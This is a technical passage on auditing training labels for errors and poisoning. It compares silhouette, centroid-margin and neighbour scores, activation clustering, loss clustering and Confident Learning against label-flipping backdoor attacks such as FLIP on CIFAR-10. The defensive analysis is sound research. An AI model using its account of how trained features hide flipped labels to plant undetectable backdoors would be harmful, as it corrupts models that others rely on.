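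With cosine distances, this is almost the silhouette's numerator with the sign reversed. The main differences from the silhouette are that Dey and Islam scale each centre to length 1 and don't divide by the larger distance. Using centres also leaves out how varied each class is, which can help. Suppose a dog lies 2 units from the centre of the dogs and 3 from the centre of the wolves, and the dogs have a variance of 9 and the wolves a variance of 1. The mean squared distance from a point to a class is the squared distance to its centre plus the variance, which gives 4 + 9 = 13 for dogs and 9 + 1 = 10 for wolves. A silhouette computed on squared distances would be −0.23, although the dog is nearer to the centre of its own class.

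Distances to the group centres are useless for finding mislabelled points when one group forms a ring around the other. The ring's centre is in the middle of the inner group, so every point is about equally far from both centres, whatever its label.

Wrong labels also shift the centres. The dog-to-cat attack moves the "cat" centre about 23% of the way from the average real cat to the average flipped image. To correct for this, Dey and Islam compute each centre, drop the 20% of the class farthest from it, and recompute the centre from the rest. They fixed the 20% in advance and did not try other values.

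They compared these scores on features from a frozen encoder. For each attack, they used each score to remove the same number of images (2,981 for trucks and deer, 2,728 for dogs and cats), then retrained the classifier.

| Score | AUPRC, truck to deer | AUPRC, dog to cat | Attack success, truck to deer | Attack success, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood disagreement | 0.61 | 0.35 | 8.6% | 53.6% |
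| Centroid margin | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.4% | 23.0% |
| Centroid margin, trimmed centres | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.2% | 25.7% |

The centroid margin was clearly better in both cases, and trimming made little difference to the retrained model. But these results cover one kind of attack on one dataset, and the attacker did not try to evade these scores. I expect the ranking to change for classes with several separate clusters, since a single centre describes them badly.

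### The scores on one small dataset

The nine points from the silhouette example show how these scores can differ. Class A was {0, 1, 2, 3, 5} and class B was {7, 8, 9, 10}, until an annotator mislabelled point 3 as B. The table uses two neighbours for the neighbour-based scores and ordinary distances for the centroid margin. A negative margin means a point is closer to its own centre.

| Score | Point 3 (wrong label) | Point 5 (right label) | Most suspicious other point |
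|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | −0.64 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| Neighbourhood disagreement | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Connectivity | 1.5 | 1.5 | at most 1 |
| IC-av | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Centroid margin | 3.4 | 0.6 | −4.6 |

Every score puts point 3 at the top, but the neighbour-based scores don't distinguish it from point 5, whose two nearest neighbours are now both labelled B. IC-av barely separates points 3 and 5. The silhouette and the centroid margin separate them more clearly because they use the whole class, and both classes here are compact.

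### Measures that rate a whole labelling

Three other well-known measures give one number for an entire labelling. For each pair of classes, the Davies–Bouldin index adds their average spreads and divides by the distance between their centres. It then averages the largest ratio for each class, so lower values are better. The Calinski–Harabasz index divides the variation between class centres by the variation within classes, after adjusting for the numbers of classes and points. The Dunn index divides the smallest distance between points of different classes by the largest distance within any class.

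To score a single label with one of these indices, an auditor has to remove the point or switch its label and measure how much the index changes. With point 3 in the wrong class, the Calinski–Harabasz index of the nine points is 10.5. Changing the label of point 3 back to A raises the index to 31.2, while changing the label of point 5 to B raises it only to 14.0, so the larger increase correctly identifies point 3 as mislabelled.

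Recomputing the Calinski–Harabasz index after switching a point's label adds little. In large classes, the switch changes the variation within classes by roughly the difference between the point's squared distances to the centres of the old and new classes. The centroid margin uses the same two distances and takes less computation.

The Dunn index has a different problem. It depends only on the most extreme distances, so one wrong label can hide another. Suppose the annotator also labels point 8 as A. The index is then 1/8, and leaving out point 3 doesn't change it, because point 8 still lies 1 unit from members of B.

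### Combining three measures

Boeva and colleagues chose the silhouette for compactness and separation, connectivity for agreement among neighbours, and IC-av for classes of irregular shape. The three scores have different scales, so the researchers combined rankings instead of adding the scores. They tried three rules:

- **Union** removes an example if at least one measure ranks it among the most suspicious.
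- **Intersection** removes it only if all three do.
- **Median rank** sorts the examples by the middle one of their three ranks and removes those at the top.

Suppose three measures each rank the examples in a class of 100, and the cut-off is the top 6. If an example ranks 2nd, 5th and 40th, the union rule removes it and the intersection rule keeps it. Its median rank is 5, so the median rule probably removes it too. If an example ranks 1st, 50th and 60th, only the union rule removes it. The median rule therefore works much like a majority vote.

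The union and intersection rules come from an earlier conference paper, *Cluster Validation Measures for Label Noise Filtering* (2018). The later study added the median and tested all three rules on ten datasets from the public UCI repository. The datasets cover handwritten digits, irises, wine, red and white wine quality, yeast, *E. coli* proteins, breast cancer, heart arrhythmia and skin disease.

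For each dataset, the researchers trained five classifiers without tuning: one-nearest-neighbour, five-nearest-neighbour, a support vector machine, naive Bayes and a decision tree. They split the data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and rotated until each part had been the test set. They did this five times with different splits. They removed 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10% of the training examples and left the test examples unchanged.

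Their baseline was the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours. In its usual form, it ignores labels.

When results were averaged over datasets and classifiers, the union rule beat the baseline in all ten combinations of removal rate and removal method, the median in nine, and intersection in none. The largest average gains came from the union rule with 4% removed from each class and the median with 10% removed from the whole dataset.

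The researchers then ran a paired t-test with 6% removed from the whole dataset. The test compares the average difference in accuracy from the baseline with how much that difference varies. There were 50 differences, one for each combination of dataset and classifier, so a t-value needs to exceed 2.01 to be significant at the 5% level.

| Rule | t-value against the baseline |
|---|---|
| Median rank | 4.61 |
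| Union | 2.85 |
| Intersection | −0.24 |

At this removal rate, the union rule's average gain was at least as large as the median's, so the median's higher t-value means its gains were more consistent.

### Removal per class or over the whole dataset

Removing a fixed percentage from every class deletes examples even from a class with no errors. In the iris data, all *Iris setosa* flowers have positive silhouettes, but removing 10% of each class deletes four or five of the 45 setosa flowers in a typical training set. Boeva and colleagues point out this drawback and suggest removing the most suspicious examples from the dataset as a whole instead.

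That works only if scores mean the same thing in every class. Neighbourhood disagreement of 90% is suspicious in any class of reasonable size, but a high IC-av may only mean that the class is sparse. Removing examples by IC-av across the whole dataset could then delete many correct examples from the sparsest class.

### How strong the evidence is

The researchers planted no label errors and measured only accuracy, so the gains may not come from removing wrong labels. Deleting correctly labelled examples near a class border can also raise accuracy, especially for one-nearest-neighbour, which copies the label of the closest training example and so benefits from a cleaner border.

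The fifty differences are also not independent, because five classifiers trained on the same filtered dataset are likely to gain or lose together. In the worst case, all five would show the same difference, leaving only ten independent results. The t-values would then be about 1.98 for the median and 1.22 for the union rule, both below the 2.26 needed for significance with ten results. The dependence is probably only partial, so the median result is fairly convincing and the union result less so. Also, the researchers chose the 6% rate for the test after seeing that all four methods did well there.

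The rules may also have removed different amounts of data. If each measure marks 6% of the examples, their union contains between 6% and 18% of the examples, and their intersection between 0% and 6%. Boeva and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted for this, so some of the difference between union and intersection could come from the number of examples removed.

The decision tree's accuracy was 0.13 with no examples removed and rose to about 0.50 as soon as removal began. The researchers attribute the low initial accuracy to mislabelled examples, but it would be surprising if so few examples caused such a large drop. Another possible explanation is a fault in the unfiltered run. Such a fault might affect the average gains over no filtering, but not the t-tests, which compare one filter with another.

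Finally, the baseline was easy to beat because it ignores labels. An ordinary picture of a truck labelled "deer" is not an outlier among all the pictures, so the baseline is unlikely to flag it. The study doesn't show that combining three measures works better than using neighbourhood disagreement or the silhouette alone.

A newer way to combine scores is to apply them in sequence. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen et al., 2026) first compares each example's label with those of its nearest neighbours. It then trains a classifier on the labels that seem clean and uses it to check the suspicious ones. It adds the labels that pass to the clean set and retrains the classifier. The classifier adds information from the whole dataset, which a neighbour vote lacks, but wrong labels that enter the clean set early can mislead it in later rounds.

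### Activation clustering

Some detectors compute the silhouette on clusters found by an algorithm such as k-means, instead of on the given labels. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses it to check whether a class consists of a clean part and a poisoned part.

They had in mind attackers who alter images as well as labels, for example by putting a sticker on stop signs and labelling them "speed limit". A network trained on these images classifies both real speed limit signs and stop signs with stickers as "speed limit", but for different reasons. The difference should be visible in its activations, the numbers that its internal units produce for each image.

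The method has four steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Record the activations of its last hidden layer for every training image, and reduce them to about ten numbers per image.
3. Split each class into two clusters with k-means.
4. Decide whether one of the two clusters is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means splits every class in two, including clean ones. One option is to compute the average silhouette of the two clusters. A high score means that the class has two distinct parts, and if the attacker controls less than half of the class, the smaller part is suspect. A high score is therefore a warning sign here, whereas a low score is the warning sign in an audit of given labels. The score also applies to a whole class rather than a single label.

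Chen and colleagues compared ten classes of digits, traffic signs and film reviews with and without poison. Silhouette scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones. They suggested a cut-off between 0.10 and 0.15. A cut-off of 0.12 would catch eight of the ten poisoned classes with no false alarms. One of the two missed classes, warning signs, scored 0.09 both with and without poison, even though k-means had separated its poisoned images perfectly.

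They preferred a slower test, which removes one cluster, trains a new network on the remaining data, and has that network classify the removed images. The images are probably clean if the network assigns most of them to their given label, and probably poisoned if it assigns most of them to one other class. The ratio of images assigned to their given label to images assigned to the other class was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

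Later results were less favourable. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean images may not separate in the feature space when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that the silhouette scores of clean sets overlapped with those of sets containing triggered images, and many clean sets scored among the highest. However, that study examined backdoors in networks trained without poisoned data, a case the method was not designed for.

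In the dog-to-cat attack, which flips labels but leaves the images untouched, Dey and Islam had to delete half the dataset to catch 90% of the flips with activation clustering. That half included 23,617 correctly labelled images. With trimmed centroid margins, they lost 2,082 correctly labelled images. Activation clustering did worse on a frozen encoder, because it ignores the labels within a class and relies on the network having learned the trigger, which a frozen encoder has not. The two clusters among the "cats" were nearly equal in size and unrelated to the flips.

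### Clustering the training losses

*CTRL*, by Chang Yue and Niraj Jha, clusters training losses instead of images. Networks tend to learn correct labels before wrong ones, so the loss on a wrong label usually stays high for longer. Yue and Jha record each example's loss after every pass through the data. The resulting loss curves can be similar even for photographs that look nothing alike.

One method smooths each example's loss curve, then uses k-means within each labelled class to sort the curves into two or three clusters. It marks the examples in the cluster or clusters with the highest losses as mislabelled. It can also divide training into two or four windows, repeat the process in each, and count how often it marks each example. These choices give 18 possible settings, each with its own list of suspect labels.

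Yue and Jha use the silhouette to help choose between the 18 lists, treating the examples marked right and those marked wrong as the two groups. They multiply it by a second score, which is higher if the network has low losses on the examples marked right and much larger losses on those marked wrong. An exponent, α, sets the weight of the second score, and at α = 0 only the silhouette counts.

In a test on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong, the method correctly classified 97.4% of labels as right or wrong when the errors could affect any pair of classes. Trusting every label would have been correct for 80.1% of them. Removing the suspect labels raised the retrained model's clean accuracy from 80.0% to 93.0%. When the errors were confined to fewer pairs of classes, the full score classified 96.2% of labels correctly and the silhouette alone 91.1%, although results varied considerably between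 the three runs.

The second score did not always help. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the silhouette alone was slightly better when few labels were wrong, and giving the second score full weight was much worse when many labels were wrong. The silhouette alone worked better on tables of numbers. Yue and Jha chose different values of α for different datasets, partly by looking at the distribution of losses, and left an automatic rule for choosing α to later work. A defender who doesn't know the true labels can't check whether the chosen value is right.

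These tests used random errors, and deliberate flips may be harder to find from losses. After the dog-to-cat attack, Dey and Islam ranked labels by the finished network's loss rather than by the full loss curves. Catching 90% of the flips this way would have required deleting 29,393 correctly labelled images, even more than with activation clustering.

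## Choosing the features in which distances are measured

The silhouette, neighbourhood disagreement and the centroid margin are all computed from distances between examples, so the features used to measure those distances limit how well they can work. A defender can use the raw features (such as pixel values or table columns), the last hidden layer of a classifier trained on the dataset's own labels, or the output of a frozen encoder.

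Raw pixels rarely work for photographs. Two pictures of the same truck taken a step apart can differ in almost every pixel, while a deer in snow and a white van on a snowy road may match in most of them. Activation clustering and several other backdoor detectors instead use an inner layer of a trained classifier. This layer is attractive because training has adapted it to these classes and the defender needs a classifier anyway, but the classifier was trained on the same labels that the audit is supposed to check.

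### How training hides a wrong label

The final layer of a classifier separates the classes with flat boundaries, so to fit the wrong label "cat" on a photograph of a dog, the network has to move that photograph's features to the cats' side.

Suppose a dog labelled "cat" starts at a mean distance of 2 from the dogs and 4 from the cats. Its silhouette is (2 − 4)/4 = −0.5, which indicates that the label is wrong. If training on the given labels moves it to a distance of 5 from the dogs and 1 from the cats, the silhouette becomes (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8, and the label looks correct. The audit is then circular, because it compares the labels with features that training has fitted to them.

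This happens with ordinary mistakes too. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators. They counted how many of 5,000 training labels looked wrong in the network's features after 2 passes through the data and again after 40. They made separate counts using a centroid margin and a vote among the ten nearest neighbours.

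| Labels actually wrong | Centroid margin, 2 passes | Centroid margin, 40 passes | Neighbour vote, 2 passes | Neighbour vote, 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 9.1% | 0.4% | 9.0% | 0.9% |
| 16.5% | 17.3% | 0.9% | 17.6% | 3.1% |
| 39.4% | 39.2% | 2.9% | 45.0% | 9.0% |

By the end of training, the network reproduced almost all the wrong labels, and both scores now missed most of them. The features were also no use for correcting the labels. Excluding the class it was labelled with, the class nearest to a mislabelled image was the true one in at most 8% of cases, while a random guess among the other nine CIFAR-10 classes would be right 11% of the time.

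These networks started from pretrained weights, so after two passes their features were probably still close to those of the original encoder. A pretrained encoder therefore helps an audit only while it stays frozen or nearly frozen. Stopping the training early is a possible compromise, but some correct labels are then flagged as wrong. On CIFAR-100 with correct labels, the two scores flagged 9% and 10% of the labels after two passes.

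The trained network still contains information about the true class, even though its distances no longer show it. Li and colleagues recovered much of this information from gradients, which describe how the network would have to change to fit an example better. They compared each gradient's pattern across the network with the typical pattern of each class, ignoring the gradient's size. On the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10, this gave an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96 after the network had fitted at least 99% of the wrong labels, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the loss.

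Scoring each label with a network that did not train on it also helps, but this can miss errors that follow a pattern. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports that about 10.5% of the labels in a collection of 400,000 scanned documents are wrong, with rates from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Yet the best published model agrees with 98.8% of the test labels. If the test labels are wrong as often as the others, that model must reproduce nearly nine tenths of the wrong ones, on pages it did not train on. Some of this may come from near-duplicates, since 35% of the test pages have one in the training set. But the annotators probably also made the same mistakes consistently enough for a model to learn them.

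### Swapping the features and keeping everything else

Dey and Islam tested how much the feature space matters by changing it while keeping the images, labels and scores the same. Their wrong labels came from FLIP, the label-only backdoor attack by Jha and colleagues. FLIP trains models with a conventional backdoor that uses altered images, then searches for labels that would make training on unaltered images follow a similar course. It flips the labels for which the search results most strongly favour a wrong class.

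Jha and colleagues had already plotted the images with flipped labels in the features of a trained network and seen them begin to merge with the attacker's target class. Nobody had measured how much this weakens an audit.

The 1,500 flips in CIFAR-10 need not all join the same two classes, because FLIP searches the whole training set. In the truck-to-deer attack, 1,297 of the flipped images were trucks and 1,209 of the new labels were "deer". Dey and Islam then scored all 50,000 labels in four feature spaces:

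- **Poisoned network:** 64 features per image from the last inner layer of a ResNet-32, a small image classifier, trained on the flipped labels.
- **Clean network:** the same layer of the same kind of network, trained in the same way on the correct labels.
- **Small frozen encoder:** 384 features from the smaller of two versions of DINOv2, a public encoder that learned from images without labels.
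- **Large frozen encoder:** 768 features from a version of DINOv2 with about four times as many parameters.

For the dog-to-cat attack, neighbourhood disagreement had an AUROC of 0.546 on the poisoned network's features, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. It reached 0.967 on the small frozen encoder's features and 0.995 on the clean network's. The differences between the scores are larger in AUPRC, for which random guessing would give 0.03.

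| Attack and score | Poisoned network | Clean network | Small frozen encoder | Large frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer: neighbourhood disagreement | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Truck to deer: centroid margin | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Truck to deer: centroid margin, trimmed centres | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Dog to cat: neighbourhood disagreement | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
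| Dog to cat: centroid margin | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Dog to cat: centroid margin, trimmed centres | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

The clean network is a control, since a defender with correct labels would not need an audit. Like the network in the first column, it is small, has only 64 features and was trained with labels, yet it finds nearly every flip. The poor results in the first column must therefore come from fitting the flipped labels. The clean network has an unfair advantage over the frozen encoders because it was trained on the correct labels for these same images, so its scores are best read as an upper bound.

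Dey and Islam conclude that the feature space, not the score, determines the result. That is clearly true of the poisoned network, where no score works well. But on frozen features, the choice of score matters about as much. For truck to deer, computing neighbourhood disagreement on the small encoder's features instead of the poisoned network's raises its AUPRC by 0.35, and then switching to the centroid margin adds another 0.36.

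The larger encoder improved every score, most of all on the harder dog-to-cat attack. It took about 20 minutes to process the dataset on a single older graphics card, compared with under 5 minutes for the smaller encoder and 56 minutes for training the classifier once. The features don't depend on the labels, so a defender can compute them once per dataset and reuse them in every later audit.

### Where frozen features make things worse

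Activation clustering, by contrast, did worse on the frozen features because it relies on the network having learned the trigger. Among the images labelled "cat" in the dog-to-cat attack, its AUROC was 0.903 on the poisoned network's features and 0.122 on the frozen ones.

With frozen features, activation clustering had an AUROC of 0.122, which is far from random and means it ranked most flipped dogs as less suspicious than most real cats. Dey and Islam consider the clusters unrelated to the flips. However, the method suspects the smaller cluster, and the two clusters held 47.7% and 52.3% of the images, so most of the dogs may have ended up in the larger one. Either way, the advantage of frozen features applies to scores that compare an example with its label.

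### What this means for the silhouette

The silhouette compares an example with its label, but Dey and Islam did not test it. With cosine distances it is very similar to the centroid margin, so it should also fail on the poisoned network, and on frozen features it should perform roughly like the centroid margin with untrimmed centres. Testing it on saved features would take seconds.

The experiment also covers only one dataset, one classifier architecture, one working trigger and one flip budget. A more basic problem is that DINOv2's features already separate the CIFAR-10 classes well enough for a nearest-neighbour classifier to get 96.3% of the images right. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the benefit comes from this separation and how much comes from DINOv2 never having seen the labels. Dey and Islam warn that the useful neighbourhoods may not form for medical scans, satellite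 images or industrial inspection images.

### Medical images

For medical scans, the choice of features depends on the disease. *CANDOR* (Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn, 2026) examined 22 encoders on 605,443 images, mostly chest X-rays. For each image with a given finding, such as a tumour, it compared the five nearest images that also had the finding with the five nearest that did not, drawn from equally large sets, and counted how often those without the finding were more similar to the original image. If an encoder's features contain no information about the finding, this should happen half the time.

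| Task | Best encoder | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour tissue | 2.7% | 11.7% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 9.9% | 24.4% |
| Malignant skin lesions | 18.7% | 37.3% |
| Chest X-ray findings | 27.7% | 46.3% |
| Glaucoma | 43.1% | 46.1% |
| Mammograms | 46.4% | 53.6% |

The study did not check the labels for errors. But if most of them are right, the percentages roughly indicate how many correct labels a neighbour-based audit would flag. Such an audit looks promising for tumour tissue but close to useless for mammograms.

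The best encoder for chest X-rays was RAD-DINO, which was trained on chest X-rays and scored 27.7% (lower is better). Four sizes of DINOv3, a general-purpose successor to DINOv2, scored between 40.5% and 42.8%. The smallest of the four did best, even though the largest has 40 times as many parameters.

Distances can also miss information that the features contain. For glaucoma, the typical encoder scored exactly 50%, yet simple classifiers trained on the same frozen features reached AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.72. In such cases, a defender might do better by training a classifier on the encoder's features and scoring only examples held out from its training, although the classifier would have to learn from the suspect labels.

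Rare findings cause a separate problem. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues searched all the chest X-rays instead of equal-sized sets, even RAD-DINO got 73% wrong. Images without a rare finding far outnumber those with it, so some will closely resemble any given scan by chance. With shuffled labels, the median error was 99.6% for the full sets and 49.8% for the equal ones. Neighbourhood disagreement has the same bias and could flag nearly every correct label in a rare class. Drawing equal numbers from each class removes the bias. The ordinary silhouette avoids it because it uses mean distances, but the version that counts only the nearest member of each class still has it.

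### Text

One comparison on text data seems to contradict the case for frozen features. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (Dang, Nguyen and Inoue, 2025) added wrong labels to two datasets, Snippets (web search results on eight topics) and IMDB (positive and negative film reviews). It then looked up each example's nearest neighbours in a separate set of 1,000 examples. The features came either from BERT, a language model trained further on the noisy labels, or from frozen Llama models, which were not trained on those labels.

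With 10% of the labels wrong at random, detection accuracy on Snippets was 89% with BERT and 62% with the largest Llama model. On IMDB it was 73% with BERT and 30% with Llama. Dang and colleagues explain the gap by saying that a general language model has not learned to separate the classes. This is especially plausible for reviews, since a model that predicts words may well place two reviews of the same film close together even if one is positive and the other negative.

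BERT also benefited from two conditions that a defender may not have. The neighbours came from examples outside its training data, so training had not adjusted their features to fit their labels. The researchers kept the version of BERT that did best on validation data, which probably limited how many wrong labels it memorised.

When they flipped labels in dense groups to imitate an attacker, BERT's accuracy on Snippets fell from 89% to 64%, while the frozen model's stayed about the same, at 63%. This is consistent with circularity, because a network easily learns a block of similar examples with the same wrong label. On IMDB, however, BERT was still more accurate, at 63% against 32%. Frozen features are independent of the labels, but this helps little if they describe the wrong property.

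Before the audit, a defender can get a rough idea of which encoder has the best features by checking how often neighbours share a label in each one. If most labels are right, higher agreement suggests better features. The comparison must leave out any model trained on the suspect labels, since that training can place examples with the same label close together even when the label is wrong.

### Scaling the columns of a table

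Tables seldom have an obvious pretrained encoder, because columns mean different things in different tables. Pickler and colleagues left detectors with external encoders out of their benchmark partly because specialised fields may have no suitable model. For tables, the defender usually measures distances in the columns themselves, so it matters how the columns are scaled.

With a single feature the units don't matter, but with several they decide how much each one counts. Take three loan applicants:

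- Ana is 25 and earns €30,000.
- Ben is 60 and earns €30,500.
- Cleo is 26 and earns €32,000.

In raw numbers, Ana is about 501 units from Ben and 2,000 from Cleo, so age hardly affects the distances. The usual remedy is to standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the standard deviations are 12 years and €15,000, Ana is 2.9 units from Ben and 0.16 from Cleo. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) standardises the columns before linking each row to its 15 nearest neighbours.

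If a typing error gives one of 1,000 applicants an income of €30 million, the standard deviation of income rises from €15,000 to about €950,000. After scaling, income then has almost no effect on the distances between the other applicants. Pickler and colleagues guard against this in several datasets by clipping values beyond the 1st and 99th percentiles before they standardise.

Categories such as the colour of a mushroom need different treatment. Pickler and colleagues turn the 22 features of a mushroom dataset into 67 columns, most of them yes-or-no, and standardise these too. That suits the classifiers they train, but it can distort distances. A yes-or-no column has a standard deviation of 0.5 if half the rows say yes and about 0.1 if 1% do. After standardising, a yes and a no are 2 units apart in the first column and about 10 in the second. A correctly labelled mushroom with a rare colour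 then looks far from the others. Leaving the yes-or-no columns unscaled avoids this distortion.

Standardising also gives a useless column as much weight as a useful one. Using knowledge of the subject to weight the columns is safer than choosing weights that separate the classes well, which would fit the features to the suspect labels and reintroduce the circularity.

### Choosing a distance

Cosine distance compares the directions of two feature vectors and ignores their lengths, which usually suits encoders. Dang and colleagues compared cosine similarity with the dot product, which also depends on length, and cosine found more wrong labels in every test with BERT and the Llama models. They noticed that mislabelled examples tended to have shorter feature vectors, which lowers their dot products with all other examples.

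Straight-line distance is a better default than cosine distance for a standardised table, because the length of a row's feature vector often carries information and cosine distance ignores it. For example, a customer one standard deviation above average in both income and spending has the features (1, 1), and a much richer customer might have (3, 3). The cosine distance between them is 0, although they are 2.8 units apart in a straight line.

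If all feature lists have length 1, cosine distance and straight-line distance put the neighbours in the same order, so neighbourhood disagreement is the same under both, but the silhouette differs. An example at a cosine distance of 0.2 from every member of its own class and 0.4 from every member of the nearest other class scores 0.5. The matching straight-line distances are 0.63 and 0.89, which give a score of 0.29. A silhouette cut-off chosen for one distance therefore doesn't carry over to the other.

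## Setting the cut-off and checking the result by retraining

Once every label has a score, the defender must decide which labels to act on. With the silhouette, the simplest rule is to flag every label that scores below zero. The defender can also flag a fixed share of the whole dataset or of each class.

### Why zero is a poor cut-off

Zero is a poor cut-off for the silhouette even when the classes are compact, because it ignores how rare wrong labels are.

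Suppose two classes differ along one feature, with centres 4 units apart and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The silhouette is zero about halfway between the centres. If 30 of the 1,000 labels in one class are wrong, flagging every example with that label beyond the halfway point catches about 29 of them but also flags 22 correct labels.

*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) describes a rule that can take the error rate into account. It fits a bell curve to the features of each of two classes and computes, for each example,

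Λ = f_alt / f_given

where f_given is the height of the labelled class's curve at that example and f_alt is the height of the other class's curve. It flags the label if Λ exceeds a threshold τ. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the odds that a particular label is wrong are Λ × ε/(1 − ε), so setting τ to (1 − ε)/ε gives the fewest mistakes. For 3% wrong labels, τ is about 32. In the example, this moves the cut-off from 2 to 2.87 units from the centre of the labelled class. The audit then catches 26 of the 30 wrong labels and flags only 2 right ones. However, the defender has to guess ε, and real features may not follow bell curves.

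The centroid margin's equivalent of the zero rule is to flag every image that lies closer to another class's centre. In the truck-to-deer attack on CIFAR-10, that would flag about 4,050 images. Only 1,500 labels are wrong, so at least 63% of the flags would be false alarms.

### Cut-offs a defender can set

Dey and Islam compared several other cut-offs on features from the small frozen encoder. One is a fixed value of 0.5. Another comes from Otsu's method, which needs no labels and splits the scores into a high and a low group whose averages differ as much as possible, allowing for group size. The last requires 1,000 trusted labels and is set so that the audit flags 5% of them.

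| Score and cut-off | Truck to deer: flagged | Truck to deer: recall | Dog to cat: flagged | Dog to cat: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood disagreement, 0.5 | 2,981 | 91.3% | 2,728 | 67.7% |
| Neighbourhood disagreement, Otsu | 5,746 | 99.1% | 5,917 | 95.7% |
| Centroid margin, 0.5 | 61 | 4.1% | 3 | 0.2% |
| Centroid margin, Otsu | 1,405 | 88.3% | 1,630 | 70.8% |
| Centroid margin, trusted labels | 3,661 | 99.3% | 3,607 | 92.2% |

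A cut-off of 0.5 makes sense for neighbourhood disagreement, where it means that most neighbours have a different label, but it is far too strict for the centroid margin. With Otsu's method, the centroid margin had a precision of about 94% for trucks and deer and 65% for dogs and cats, much higher than neighbourhood disagreement had with either cut-off. But Otsu's method always splits the scores in two, even if every label is right, so a defender can't use it to find out whether any labels are wrong.

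In their main retraining tests, Dey and Islam deleted the 2,981 and 2,728 images that neighbourhood disagreement flags at a cut-off of 0.5. They did not retrain a network using the Otsu cut-off.

### Cutting across classes or within them

A single cut-off for the whole dataset can give very poor results with SPECTRE, a backdoor defence published in 2021, because its scores, like IC-av scores, are not comparable between classes. SPECTRE uses the features of a network trained on the suspect labels. For each class separately, it estimates how the features of clean images vary, then scores each image by how unusual it is relative to that variation, so a score that is extreme among trucks may be ordinary among cats.

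In the dog-to-cat attack, Dey and Islam first deleted the 2,728 images with the highest SPECTRE scores in the whole dataset. The class "cat" held 1,499 of the 1,500 flipped labels, but 2,372 of the deleted images were from other classes, so recall was only 0.233. When they deleted the same number of images from "cat" alone, recall was 0.805.

The global ranking did not show which class was under attack. About 13% of all images were labelled "cat", and 13% of the deleted images came from that class, as expected if the scores carried no information about the class. Within "cat", the ranking was very good, since about 350 of the 356 deleted images had flipped labels.

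The recall of 0.805 requires knowing which class the attacker chose. A defender who doesn't know has to delete the same share of every class. Deleting 2,728 images this way removes 5.5% of each class, including about 355 images labelled "cat", so recall can't exceed 24%. To catch most of the flips, the defender must delete a much larger share of every class, including those with no flips.

Rare classes cause a similar problem for detectors that use a classifier's confidence. In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) built a toy dataset with 90 points in one class and 10 in the other, then flipped five labels in each. The ten points that a standard detector ranked as most suspicious were all in the small class, because the classifier was generally underconfident about that class.

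Their remedy is to calibrate the classifier, adjusting its confidence to match how often it is right, so that about 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. After calibration, the detector found wrong labels in both classes. Across 19 text and tabular datasets, uncalibrated detectors typically removed examples of small classes faster than other examples, while calibrated ones removed both at about the same rate. Classifiers trained on the remaining data also did better.

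Calibration requires separate labelled examples. About 100 gave most of the benefit, and when those examples had wrong labels too, the results were not significantly worse than without calibration. But calibration applies to probabilities, so it can't correct a silhouette score directly.

Deleting a fixed share of each class keeps the audit from wiping out small classes, but it assumes that every class has a similar error rate. Pickler and colleagues describe a class in Clothing1M, a set of photographs from shopping websites, with 149 right labels and 1,185 wrong ones. Deleting a tenth of that class leaves more than 1,000 wrong labels. Most detectors did no better than chance on it, understandably, since most of its labels are wrong.

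### Confident Learning

Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, estimates a separate budget for each class. One common version has four steps:

1. Train classifiers by cross-validation, so that each example gets its class probabilities from a model that did not train on it.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the examples labelled with it. This average is the threshold for the class.
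3. For each label, count the examples whose probability for some other class exceeds that class's threshold.
4. Use the counts to estimate how many labels in each class are wrong, and flag that many, starting with the examples whose own label has the lowest probability.

Suppose the threshold for "dog" is 0.7. An image labelled "cat" with a 0.75 probability of being a dog then counts as a likely dog. If 1,000 images are labelled "cat", and 900 count as likely cats, 60 count as likely dogs and 40 exceed no threshold, the estimated error rate is 60/960, or 6.25%. The method therefore flags 6.25% of the 1,000 images, which is the 62 or 63 with the lowest probability of being a cat.

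This avoids taking the same share from every class, but the estimate depends on a classifier trained on other suspect labels. In nearly all settings of the benchmark by Pickler and colleagues, Confident Learning missed more errors than a simple score that compares the network's output for the given label with its highest output for any other label.

### Deleting, relabelling or reviewing

The best action depends on what share of the flagged images are mislabelled. With a cut-off of 0.5, neighbourhood disagreement flags 2,728 images in the dog-to-cat attack. About 1,015 of these are mislabelled, and about 1,710 are labelled correctly.

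- Deleting them leaves 485 wrong labels among 47,272 images, or about 1%.
- Replacing every flagged label automatically corrects at most 1,015 labels and makes about 1,710 right ones wrong. The dataset then has about 2,200 wrong labels, more than the 1,500 it started with.
- If people check each image and make no mistakes, 485 wrong labels remain and no data is lost.

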